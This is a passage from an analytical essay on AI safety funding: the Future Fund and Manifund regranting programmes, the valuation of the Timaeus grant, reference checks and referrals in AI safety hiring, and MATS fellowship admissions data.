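The staff were also disappointed that the open call attracted so few founders from outside their circle. Most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. But three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to hear about a new fund and design a project. One reader, Minh Nguyen, had ties to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency but learned of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The call did reach some people the staff might have missed, such as Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who received $1.5 million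 to work on the theory of AI alignment with students and collaborators.

The Future Fund didn't tell most rejected applicants why it had turned them down. Beckstead said that writing 1,700 explanations would have taken his team away from its other work. Ferenc Huszár replied that a team that couldn't give useful feedback on thousands of applications probably couldn't judge them well in two weeks either. That seems too strong, since explaining a rejection tactfully takes much longer than deciding on it. But a panel that never has to state its reasons loses one of the advantages of formal review.

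### The evaluation that never came

Parker Whitfill suggested that the fund could later compare the grants made by different kinds of regrantor, because chance had partly decided who took part. Economists use a similar method to study judges who receive cases at random. The fund could also compare open-call applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, who should have been almost as good. Both methods required someone to track down the applicants a few years later, including those who weren't funded.

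The fund planned a systematic review of the regranting trial after it ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the review never appeared. That left only the staff's first impressions of the trial, which had included an element of randomness by design. Manifund adopted regranting the following year and lets donors and its own staff pick the regrantors.

### Secret names

The Future Fund's secrecy about its regrantors annoyed some people looking for money. One commenter, quinn, wanted to look up the email address of every regrantor interested in a particular subject. Jeff Kaufman replied that a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests. Ryan Carey worried that applicants would work their way down the list until they found the one person willing to fund something harmful. Another commenter, Gavin, had heard from a former grantmaker who quit partly because people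 kept sucking up to them.

Gavin also saw dangers in secrecy: favouritism, too little accountability, and even more socialising in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting the right person. People with no connections could apply through the open call instead while it was running, but by July the fund had no plans for another in the next few months. Gavin suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached.

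Secrecy also lowers the reputational risk of vouching. A named regrantor who funds a friend's hopeless project risks looking foolish to everyone in the field, while an anonymous one risks only the opinion of the fund's staff, who had already agreed not to examine merit very closely.

Manifund chose to publish everything, and people asked regrantors for donations. A moderator removed a comment from the profile of Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works at Google DeepMind, and Manifund left a notice in its place reminding users not to ask regrantors for donations there.

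### Manifund from 2023 to 2026

Manifund started in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. The donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets. Manifund's team chose those with $50,000 budgets, including two of its own members, Chen and Rachel Weinberg. Weinberg was building the website and had just married Chen.

An anonymous commenter called this "kind of corrupt". Chen answered that the people who built the site had to use it themselves, and that he had told the main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and wrote that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker. She still thought it was the right decision, because her use of the site had improved it and the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Others complained that the group was too concentrated in the Bay Area, where she and Chen knew more people,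 and the two conceded the point.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026. The cycle that began in April 2025 accounts for 146 of those grants and $2 million. About half of the 146 were for roughly $5,000 or less and paid for things like a student's trip to present a poster, a few months of an independent researcher's time, or a musical about AI safety.

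Most of the money went elsewhere. Four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the total. Five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $25,000 of the Lightcone money, admitted that it wasn't the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Manifund (2025) had told regrantors that good grants were often "local, small & fast", and that organisations which had already raised $1 million should be known to larger funders.

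The public write-ups are the most useful part of the programme for anyone trying to judge it. The form has fields for the main points in favour, the donor's reservations, how the donor chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS research fellowship, paid for two months of office space for a new AI safety hub in Sydney. He praised the organiser and the local talent, doubted whether the city had enough talented people to fill the office, and disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to the organisation that had asked for the money. When he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a group supporting speculative research, he wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research and would rather defer to experts.

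Other regrantors were just as open about relying on secondhand opinion. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research in Sydney and said that colleagues had influenced his view "extremely heavily". Thomas Larsen supported a project on acausal interactions (roughly, coordination between agents that cannot communicate) after hearing good things from several people he trusted. Both had collected informal references, and readers of the site can at least see that they did.

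Jesse Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed the programme for Manifund and named three grants that he thought fitted it badly:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, an established forecasting group, for a benchmark whose details were confidential.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which already had several institutional funders and might have been growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.
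- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.

Richardson liked the publication, but a donor who wants to support Hendrycks's own organisation can do that directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only two weeks old. He said his earlier grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models would have been a fairer example, because it had similar features and more time to produce results. A year later Manifund listed that grant among its greatest successes.

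### Does one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund's proudest success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn. In August 2023 four regrantors gave Timaeus its first research funding, $143,000 for a six-month project. SFF gave it $455,000 a few months later, and larger grants followed. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

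Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the first $143,000 would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and its donors investors. It attributes 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so $32 million is a 53-fold increase. At that rate, the $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its entire history.

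Manifund picked the winner in hindsight. Manifund (2026) even asked an AI system to rank its old grants and took most of its "top hits" from the top of the list. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a venture fund with one winner big enough to cover every loss has still made money. But one winner doesn't show that the regrantors would succeed again, since one of the 201 projects had to turn out the most successful, whoever had chosen them.

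The arithmetic is more fragile. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself to investors each year, but forgets that each sale shrinks the share of the earlier owners. If *s* is the share sold in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first stake is worth

(143,000 / 599,700) × (credit to Timaeus) × (1 − s)³.

Manifund's figure requires *s* to be zero, but a company has to sell some of its equity to raise money. If *s* is 20%, the early investors keep only 51% of their original share (0.8³), and the stake is worth $3.9 million, which is too little to repay the programme. The stake repays the programme only if *s* is below about 12%.

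It is also uncertain how much credit Timaeus deserves for Resolution's grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is guaranteed, and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund estimates that roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus, and most of the rest came from the UK AI Security Institute. Crediting Timaeus with half of the grant would make Manifund's own grant to Timaeus look far better than Manifund claims. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute. Perhaps Coefficient would have backed him with different colleagues.

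| Credit to Timaeus | Stake if early shares never shrink | Stake if 20% is sold each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of $160 million | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 20% of $160 million (Manifund's choice) | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 20% of the guaranteed $108 million | $5.15 million | $2.6 million |
| 5% of $160 million | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |

Better estimates of these numbers would still measure the cost of the research rather than its value. An investor who sells a stake gets money she can spend, but when Coefficient gives Resolution $160 million, it is paying for research whose value nobody yet knows. If Coefficient has made a mistake, Manifund's method still counts it as a success for the first donors.

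In its original application to Manifund, the Timaeus team said it had already sent similar requests to SFF and to another funder, Lightspeed Grants. Richardson thought it "probable" that the later money would have come even without the $143,000. If there was an 80% chance of that, the first grant would deserve credit for a fifth of the $7.6 million, about $1.5 million, plus the value of starting sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, said that the team started months earlier because of the regrant, and he was "pretty sure" that the public support helped it win over SFF and others. A few months' head start for a good research group might easily be worth $143,000, which is a much smaller and more believable claim than Manifund's.

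Timaeus later asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 and received $80,680, according to its *Final update and close-out* (2026). It dropped one of its four planned projects and never built the detector for hidden backdoors that it had promised as part of another, though some of the work led to published papers. Other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute, paid for most of its work during that period.

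Some readers of Manifund's post wanted to apply the investment analogy literally. Under one proposal, a large funder that supports a project would also repay the small donor who funded it first. Small donors now hold back when they expect Coefficient to pay, and the prospect of repayment would give them a reason to move quickly. However, it would reward them most reliably for funding projects that Coefficient would have funded anyway.

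### How one endorsement became four

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was the main funder of the first Timaeus grant. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew how Hoogland worked. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot for regranting". A donor can easily learn that Hubinger is an expert, but can't as easily learn which of his former students deserve money.

Weinberg, Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch supplied the rest. Manifund says in an invitation to new regrantors that Weinberg and Kidd added funds because of Hubinger's "funding and endorsement". Kidd gave $20,000, according to his public ledger. He may have had his own opinion of Hoogland, since he helped run the fellowship where Hubinger had been the mentor. Weinberg says she had no qualifications as a grantmaker.

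When Timaeus introduced itself that October, it named all four as the leading funders behind its Manifund grant. Anyone reading that list would reasonably have counted four endorsements. Manifund believes that the regrantors' public comments then helped persuade SFF. Richardson took the number of regrantors as evidence from "multiple different experts", but their vouches were correlated, since at least two of them had followed the first.

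Hubinger relied on other people too. In his Manifund write-up of a grant to an independent researcher named Lawrence, he mentioned that someone he trusted had recommended it. He also had his own reasons, including Lawrence's track record. A later regrantor who followed Hubinger would have been relying partly on a recommendation from someone the write-up doesn't name.

Public write-ups make this kind of copying easier, but also easier to detect. With secret regrantors, SFF would have seen only that Timaeus had money. On Manifund, it could read why Hubinger thought well of the project and check whether the others had added anything. Manifund could help by asking each regrantor to say what they knew about a project before they saw who else had funded it.

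Sometimes no regrantor wanted to be the first to fund a project. Chen remembers a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, another safety organisation, in which every regrantor thought both were obviously good but hoped someone else would pay.

### Part-time grantmakers

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. By then, the professional has already funded the best projects she knows about, while an engineer or a mentor may know two or three she has never heard of. Handing budgets to 20 people is also quicker than hiring and training 20 grantmakers.

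Becker's grant to Robert Long supports this argument better than Timaeus does. Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, had ideas for experiments at leading AI companies but wasn't sure whether to ask for help. Becker gave him $7,200 to work for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of an Anthropic model before its release. An open call couldn't have chosen Long's project at that point, because he hadn't applied for anything.

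Becker had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but his contacts seldom mattered. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he reported that only one of his first eight grants, which totaled about $51,000, had come from asking his network for suggestions. Only the grant to Long had depended on private knowledge that he would have had anyway. He guessed that he hadn't met enough people in person that year, and that a $50,000 budget was too small to attract the most ambitious ideas.

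He also expected a regrantor's results to decline quickly, because her first few grants go to the excellent people she already knows, and after that she has to search like everyone else. If he is right, giving the same regrantors larger budgets will produce disappointing results, and Manifund will need a steady supply of new regrantors. Someone must then decide whom to trust with $50,000, which is the same problem of judging people, applied to regrantors instead of grantees.

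So far Manifund has tended to look for regrantors within its own network. Several of its 2025 regrantors had worked at organisations it had funded, and its 2026 wish list includes Hoogland, Long and two other former grantees. This makes some sense, since founders often recognise good founders. But it also means that a researcher's best route to a regranting budget is to have received a grant from someone who already had one. Kidd noticed a related problem when he funded a study of how much good AI safety organisations do. The study might evaluate projects he had supported, and their success would probably affect whether he stayed a regrantor. To limit the conflict, he paid only part of the cost and asked the researcher to publish the results.

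Part-time regrantors are also short of time. Manifund would like at least five hours a month from them, but the people with the best judgment often have the least time. Chen found that the poor fits in Richardson's review involved a large sum, an organisation that already had money, and a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor. A full-time grantmaker would have had more time to look for something less obvious, but might have had no reason to spend an afternoon on a sum as small as Long's $7,200.

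### AI company employees with their own money

For 2026, Manifund hopes to raise between $2 million and $5 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million for top-ups and costs. It also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies. In the past they had good judgment but little money they could easily give away, and some of them are now rich.

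Employees who want to give away at least $50,000 in 2026 can already sign up as self-funded regrantors. They choose the recipients, and Manifund handles the contracts, payments and legal sponsorship, which are a nuisance to arrange for small grants such as a student's plane ticket. Manifund tested the arrangement with Leo Gao, who asked for help with a microgrants programme and launched it the same day. By the time Manifund wrote about it, he had made ten grants of $10,000.

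Regrantors who spend their own money have a good reason to be careful, but they are also harder to correct. A donor can stop funding a regrantor who chooses badly, whereas nobody can stop an employee who funds her own account from adding more money. The public write-ups are then the main check on her, and they work only if she cares what readers think.

The plan also fits poorly with Manifund's 2025 description of regranting as a decentralising force that starts independent organisations instead of concentrating talent inside AI companies. Manifund's wish list for 2026 has a section for employees of those companies, with five people from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Not everyone on the list had agreed to take part. These employees understand the research well and meet promising newcomers through mentoring, as Hubinger met Hoogland, but they may be less keen on a project that would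 embarrass their employer or slow it down.

Manifund has tried to balance the list by also naming Michael Trazzi, who organises protests such as Stop the AI Race. But Trazzi would probably need a donor to fund his budget, whereas an Anthropic engineer could fund her own.

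## Reference checks and referrals at AI safety employers

A regrantor can try out a stranger with a few thousand dollars, but an employer commits a salary, a manager's time and often access to confidential work, and a bad hire is hard to undo. AI safety organisations therefore like to hear from people who know the candidate. They can ask while looking for candidates, while shortlisting, privately at any point in the round, and in a formal reference check before the offer.

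### Finding candidates

Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) describes a $5,000 reward for anyone, on staff or not, who recommends someone the funder later hires. The reward goes only to the first person to suggest a given candidate. Coefficient Giving's recruiters also ask a network of well-connected people to suggest candidates.

METR's referral bonuses vary with the job. Soon after taking its present name, METR offered $5,000 for a successful referral. METR's *Director of Operations* (2026) offered $10,000, and its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, for a job paying $250,000 to $450,000, offered $21,000. A referral bonus does little harm as long as the employer still tests the candidate. But if the employer later asks the referrer for a reference, the referrer could earn up to $21,000 by helping the candidate get hired.

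One AI safety recruiter gets better names by asking about a particular skill, such as choosing good research questions, than by asking who is excellent. The recruiter also asks people who turn down a job to suggest someone else. Each new name comes from somebody already in the network, so a search like this can go on for a long time without reaching anyone outside it.

Both employers also try to widen their pool of applicants. Coefficient has two full-time staff recruiting people from a wider range of backgrounds, and its recruiters attended conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India in 2025. It declines calls with prospective applicants, partly for fairness. METR (2026) tells applicants that it would rather review a larger pool than miss someone promising. But outsiders can only apply for advertised jobs. By one rough count in the summer of 2026, the public could apply for only about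 110 of some 200 openings in the field.

### Tests and the final check

Coefficient's staff read every application and then usually set a paid work test before any interview. They grade the test without knowing who took it, so a friend inside the organisation can get someone noticed but can't raise the grade. A test may take a candidate five hours, and grading a round of tests may take a week. Large language models have made writing skill harder to assess, so Coefficient is designing tests that depend more on judgment.

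According to METR's *Careers*, candidates face some combination of a code screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR's general application form describes a longer trial of one to four weeks. A trial lets the employer see firsthand some of what a former colleague could report, but few people with a full-time job can spare four weeks.

Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV. About half of the company's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. This should help unknown applicants who have work to show.

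In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), a founder of Apollo Research who had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year wrote that connections help a little but that hiring is fairly meritocratic. Part of the evidence came from the founder's own rejections in 2022. Each time the founder learned who had got the job, it seemed obvious that the other person was a better fit. But someone who knows most of the people hired is already in the network, and can't say much about applicants whom nobody knew. One commenter, who had screened many CVs, called the process very noisy and learned far more from a ten-hour task.

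The formal reference check comes late in hiring. Coefficient Giving does it after the work tests and interviews, just before the offer. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers applicants in the United States, allows the company to contact referees once it has decided to hire someone. The purpose is to confirm what the applicant has said about jobs and qualifications, which is much narrower than assessing how good the applicant is.

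Checking references late in the hiring process spares referees unnecessary work. A commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, about hiring at the Effective Altruism Foundation, wanted employers to wait until they had decided to make an offer. Early requests had put the commenter off applying for jobs, because giving references is a burden and one can ask people only a few times. The drawback of waiting is that the employer has already spent weeks choosing a favourite and may not want to hear anything bad.

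### Why employers ask around

A manager with more than ten years of hiring experience around effective altruism defends informal references in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*. Large companies and local governments often confirm only a former employee's dates and job title, which protects them from disputes. These employers can absorb one mediocre hire, but a start-up may not survive a mediocre early employee. A small field also helps keep referees honest, since they will meet the employer again.

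The manager's ideal referee has worked with both the employer and the applicant, so the employer knows how well this person judges the relevant skills and how freely they praise. Suppose Ana and the employer once worked with the same ten people, and Ana called two of them "very good". If she says the same about an applicant, the employer knows roughly what she means and can ask her whether the applicant is better than either of those two. The same praise from a stranger is harder to interpret because the employer doesn't know how many people the stranger would describe that way.

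*What I've learned from informal background checks in EA* reports that referees picked by the candidate reveal little. Its author prefers to ask trusted mutual contacts who worked with the person when things were going badly. The author asks them what went wrong, how the person handled it, and whether they would work closely with the person again. These checks twice led the author to avoid somebody because of several small warning signs. Nobody can tell whether either decision was right, and the author admits that other people might have judged the same signs differently.

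### Hearing people with a conflict of interest

The people who know an applicant best often have a stake in the result. A colleague from the same laboratory can describe an applicant's work in detail, but will also share in the prestige if the applicant wins a grant. The manager who defends informal references would listen to such people but give their views less weight. One organisation where the manager worked instead barred departing employees from helping to choose their replacements, in case they favoured people like themselves, and so lost the advice of those who knew the job best.

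How much to discount a reference depends on whether the referee has reason to favor or oppose the applicant. A close collaborator is like the lenient referee in the earlier calculation, whose praise barely improved an applicant's chances but whose refusal to praise hurt them badly. An employer should therefore give more weight to a friend's doubts than to a friend's praise, and do the reverse with a rival. Both can also supply easily checked facts, such as which part of a joint paper the applicant wrote.

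None of this works unless the employer knows about the conflict. People usually disclose that they share an employer with the applicant, but may be slower to disclose a past romantic relationship. It also helps to keep the person giving the reference out of the decision, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with conflicted Recommenders in 2021.

### What candidates don't know

One reader of the manager's essay, who also hires people, had noticed informal references becoming more common and had started refusing most requests for them. This reader now asks the employer to get the candidate's consent first. The reader thought that, in many cases, the candidate would not be comfortable knowing that the conversation was taking place.

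Some of the requests were about people who worked for the reader at the time. Those employees had often already mentioned that they were looking for another job. If they hadn't, the call would have revealed it to their boss.

A referee who dismissed the candidate may also be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the parties to criticise one another, and may not be free to say so. The referee then says only that they would rather not comment. An employer who takes that as a bad sign may reject the candidate because of a standard contract clause.

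Even a referee who speaks freely can be wrong, and a candidate who never hears the remark can't correct it. Suppose an employer asks three contacts about each candidate. Each contact has a 5% chance of saying something unfair and damaging about a good candidate, and a 30% chance of knowing and reporting it when a candidate has behaved badly. If the contacts' answers are independent, there is about a 14% chance that at least one contact unfairly damages a good candidate, and about a 66% chance that at least one reports a candidate's bad behavior.

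| The employer rejects a candidate if | Good candidates lost | Bad behaviour caught |
|---|---|---|
| one contact objects | 14% | 66% |
| at least two contacts object | 0.7% | 22% |

Requiring a second objection protects good candidates but misses most misconduct. Employers would do better to investigate after a single objection, and to tell the candidate what the concern is without saying who raised it. They can't always keep the source anonymous, because the details of an incident may identify the person who reported it.

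When employers share contacts, a good candidate is more likely to get an unfair reference at all of them. If each contact has a one in twenty chance of saying something unfair, independently of the others, the chance that five employers who ask five different people all hear something unfair is about three in ten million. If they all ask the same person, it is one in twenty. After five rejections, the candidate naturally concludes that the fault is theirs.

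Sourcegraph, a software company, says in its handbook page *Reference checks* that it never holds a reference call without the candidate's explicit consent. The company chooses which former managers and colleagues it wants to speak to, which makes it harder for a candidate to offer only admirers. But the candidate can still block a call with the one person who knows about a serious problem.

A weaker rule would keep most of the benefit. Employers could say at the start that they may consult people the candidate has not listed, let the candidate rule out anyone, such as a current boss, and make the calls only for finalists. The reader who refuses most requests thinks candidates deserve at least to know that such conversations happen. Candidates who know can prepare to give their side of a story.

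The manager also advises candidates to ask people who used to work for their prospective boss. This makes the exchange a little fairer, though a newcomer to the field seldom knows whom to ask. According to Anthropic's privacy policy, applicants may have a legal right to see the personal information the company holds about them, including employees' comments about their applications, though this is of little use for remarks that nobody wrote down.

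### What hiring managers told interviewers

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, all conducted by John Teichman. Interviewees came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and governments, and more worked on technical research than on policy. The strongest hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, which counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers said they could not risk a hiring mistake because supervisors were in short supply.

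Fellowships help because employers can watch people work for months. Redwood Research directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and to Astra, a similar programme. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are valuable, and was asking for donations when it published the results. But its account of the shortage of supervisors agrees with what other employers have said.

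*AI safety is maturing* (2026) looks at generalists, such as operations staff. The interviewers were generalists trying to enter the field. They approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. The study reports eight interviews, but one was a written response and another was a second conversation with the same person, so there seem to have been seven interviewees. Most worked in policy or in training and supporting newcomers, and none of the early interviews covered technical research organisations.

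Four of those people said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied the same. Hires came through conferences, direct approaches to acquaintances and suggestions from departing staff. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. One small research organisation had no shortage because a referral had just filled its vacancy.

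With a result of six out of seven, the true share of employers that rely on connections could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, even if the seven had been a random sample. They were not, because people with hiring problems had more reason to answer. Interviews like these are good for showing how a practice works and why managers like it, but they can't show that people with referrals do better work, because neither study followed the hires or examined rejected applicants.

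*Survey results*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports advice from 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. They told job seekers to publish their work, attend events and get to know people. Publishing is much easier than the other two for a newcomer in Nairobi.

### Commitment to the mission or wasted talent

Employers who hire from their network often say they want people who care about the mission. Some managers in *AI safety is maturing* put commitment first, because a new employee can learn about AI safety on the job but is unlikely to start caring about it. Others put professional skill first, arguing that anyone willing to work in the field for its salaries and modest career prospects must already be committed.

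The second argument works better for a small charity than for the best-paying employers. METR advertised a technical job in 2026 with a salary of up to $503,116, and Anthropic's shares have made some of its staff rich. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic asks all candidates in a culture interview about placing the mission above the future share price. According to one source, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. An interview question gives strangers the same chance as friends, but an ambitious applicant can guess the right answer. A former colleague who had seen the applicant give up money for a principle could provide better evidence.

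Most members of a network know only that the candidate attends the same events and reads the same blogs. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* objects to treating this as evidence of shared values and suggests building organisations that can succeed without assuming personal trust. In the discussion that followed, its author, sawyer, guessed that about half of the similarity people perceive among effective altruists is just jargon and a common way of speaking. Judging candidates by that language could favour a careerist who learned it in a few months over a nurse or civil servant who worries about AI but doesn't use it.

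There is some evidence that employers' caution harms them. One manager in *AI safety is maturing* described researchers who ran operations with no background in it and made decisions that others had to correct. Another organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved its efficiency. The manager who had hired the most people thought experience in other non-profits was the best sign of a good operations employee. Managers disagreed about what to look for in people who would supervise research. One thought a background close to research was essential, while another thought seniority mattered more because newcomers could learn the context in weeks.

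In 2023, critics made a related complaint about Redwood, writing that it hired almost entirely from the effective altruism movement and had few senior machine learning researchers. They thought specialists could have warned it that an early project, which tried to make a language model extremely reliable by training it on hostile examples, was likely to fail. Redwood did have experienced outside advisers, and the same critics admired one of its later papers. Hiring more widely might have saved Redwood time, but one failed project is weak evidence about its hiring policy.

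Employers and matchmakers give conflicting accounts of hiring for senior operations jobs. In a rough count in mid-2026, only 7 of 27 searches had succeeded in the previous six months, and about half of those seven were closed to the public. Managers said that hardly anyone met their standard. But a bootcamp organiser who commented on *AI safety is maturing* was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the bootcamp attracts many accomplished professionals, often with an interest in AI safety. These professionals may be less suitable than they look on paper, or some young founders may say they want a senior colleague without being ready to let one make decisions.

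Some supporters of network hiring would hold an open round only after running out of contacts, because they think most communications or fundraising jobs don't require an exceptional person. The reader who refuses most informal references makes a narrower case for hiring familiar people, having found that hiring without a careful process worked only for people they had already worked with extensively. Such hires are less risky, but probably less likely to be outstanding. This is a good argument for trusting close experience of someone's work, but it doesn't cover a friend of a friend.

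Another reader proposed letting a few rejected applicants, chosen at random, go on to the next stage, which could help settle the dispute. If an employer rejects 200 people on their CVs, it could give ten of them the work test anyway and grade it blind. If two of the ten passed, the employer would have reason to think it had turned away about 40 people who could pass, though with only ten tests the true number could be much lower or higher. The manager who wrote the original essay already watches what rejected applicants go on to do at other organisations. That catches mistakes only when another employer hires the person, so it will miss many people whom nobody in the field knows.

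## References in admission to the MATS fellowship

References also play a part in admission to fellowships, where newcomers can impress employers. The MATS fellowship (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) lasts about 12 weeks and takes place in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, many from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS has also compared applicants' referees with how the applicants fared, so hiring managers' beliefs about references can be compared with some data.

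### From application to offer

MATS organises its research into streams, each with its own agenda and one or more mentors. In the summer 2026 round, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest, and this central score mostly determined who could apply to individual streams. Mentors reviewed those applicants, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

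| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 (first screen) | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 (mentors' review) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS collected references during Stage 2, and reviewers could read them in Stage 3. The timing is similar for the winter 2027 cohort. Applicants name two referees at the start, but MATS contacts the referees of only some candidates who reach Stage 2. These are listed references, unlike the informal ones that many employers prefer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that referees answer MATS's questions on a form instead of writing a letter, which saves them work and makes their answers easier to compare.

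In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported that applicants to both MATS and the Astra fellowship could use the same references for each. The referees for yeedrag were a professor and a manager at an insurance company. Astra made yeedrag an offer and MATS did not, so the shared references evidently didn't determine both decisions.

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they also rely on what MATS has described as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 12 advisers assessed 87 prospective mentors, and every candidate but one was rated by at least three advisers. That is more fresh checking than a typical vouching chain involves. But the advisers came from AI safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers,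 as do many mentors, so a mentor who reads a reference from an AI safety organisation may well know the person who gave it.

### Who did the analysis

The analysis names no author and is on a website separate from MATS's own. It almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it uses individual applications and mentors' private evaluations, advises on the design of the next round, and attributes the labelling of referees to "Sanyu". According to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, Rajakumar is a programme manager who runs the application process.

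MATS (2026) dated the work 10 May 2026. An AI agent probably did much of it, because the methods notes in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cite a CLAUDE.md file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent keep their instructions for it. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables, so the counts are a safer guide than the commentary. For example, one summary links government referees to a lower chance of being ranked, while the table beside it shows a higher one.

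### Referees and mentors' rankings

Each applicant to the summer 2026 cohort could list up to two referees, and an AI labeller sorted the referees into eight types by where they worked. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compared applicants who had a referee of a given type with those who didn't. The table leaves out 76 applicants with a referee of unknown type.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants with one | Ranked | Ranked among applicants without one |
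|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

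Streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, nearly three times the rate for applicants without one. MATS gives no margin of error for this gap of 12 percentage points, but the counts give a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, 140 of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked had no such referee.

Part of the gap comes from 412 applicants with no referee on record, only three of whom were ranked. Many had left the process before references mattered. Excluding all 412 raises the rate for applicants who had only other kinds of referee to 8.9% and narrows the gap to about 11 points.

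A fairer comparison covers the 791 applicants on the empirical track (mostly experiments on AI models) who got as far as applying to streams. MATS uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well a single fact about applicants predicts whether a stream ranked them. Given one applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the AUC is the chance of guessing correctly which is which from that fact alone, tossing a coin if it is the same for both. An AUC of 0.5 means the fact is useless, and 1 means it is a perfect guide.

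Referee type weakly predicts whether an applicant was ranked. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation had an AUC of 0.568 (95% interval 0.533 to 0.607), and the share of applicants with such a referee was about 14 percentage points higher among those ranked than among those not ranked. All the referee types and the number of referees together reached an AUC of 0.629 (0.578 to 0.674), compared with 0.678 for the central score in the same group.

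MATS presents this as the signal in references "beyond other features", but the model can't show that because it included only referee types and the number of referees. Someone would have to add the central score to the model to find out whether mentors learned anything from the referee's workplace that wasn't already in the score.

The referee's workplace may mostly reflect how long an applicant has been involved in AI safety. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, years of involvement predicted ranking about as well as the referee's workplace did, with an AUC of 0.573 among the 470 applicants in this group with usable answers.

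### Referees and mentors' evaluations

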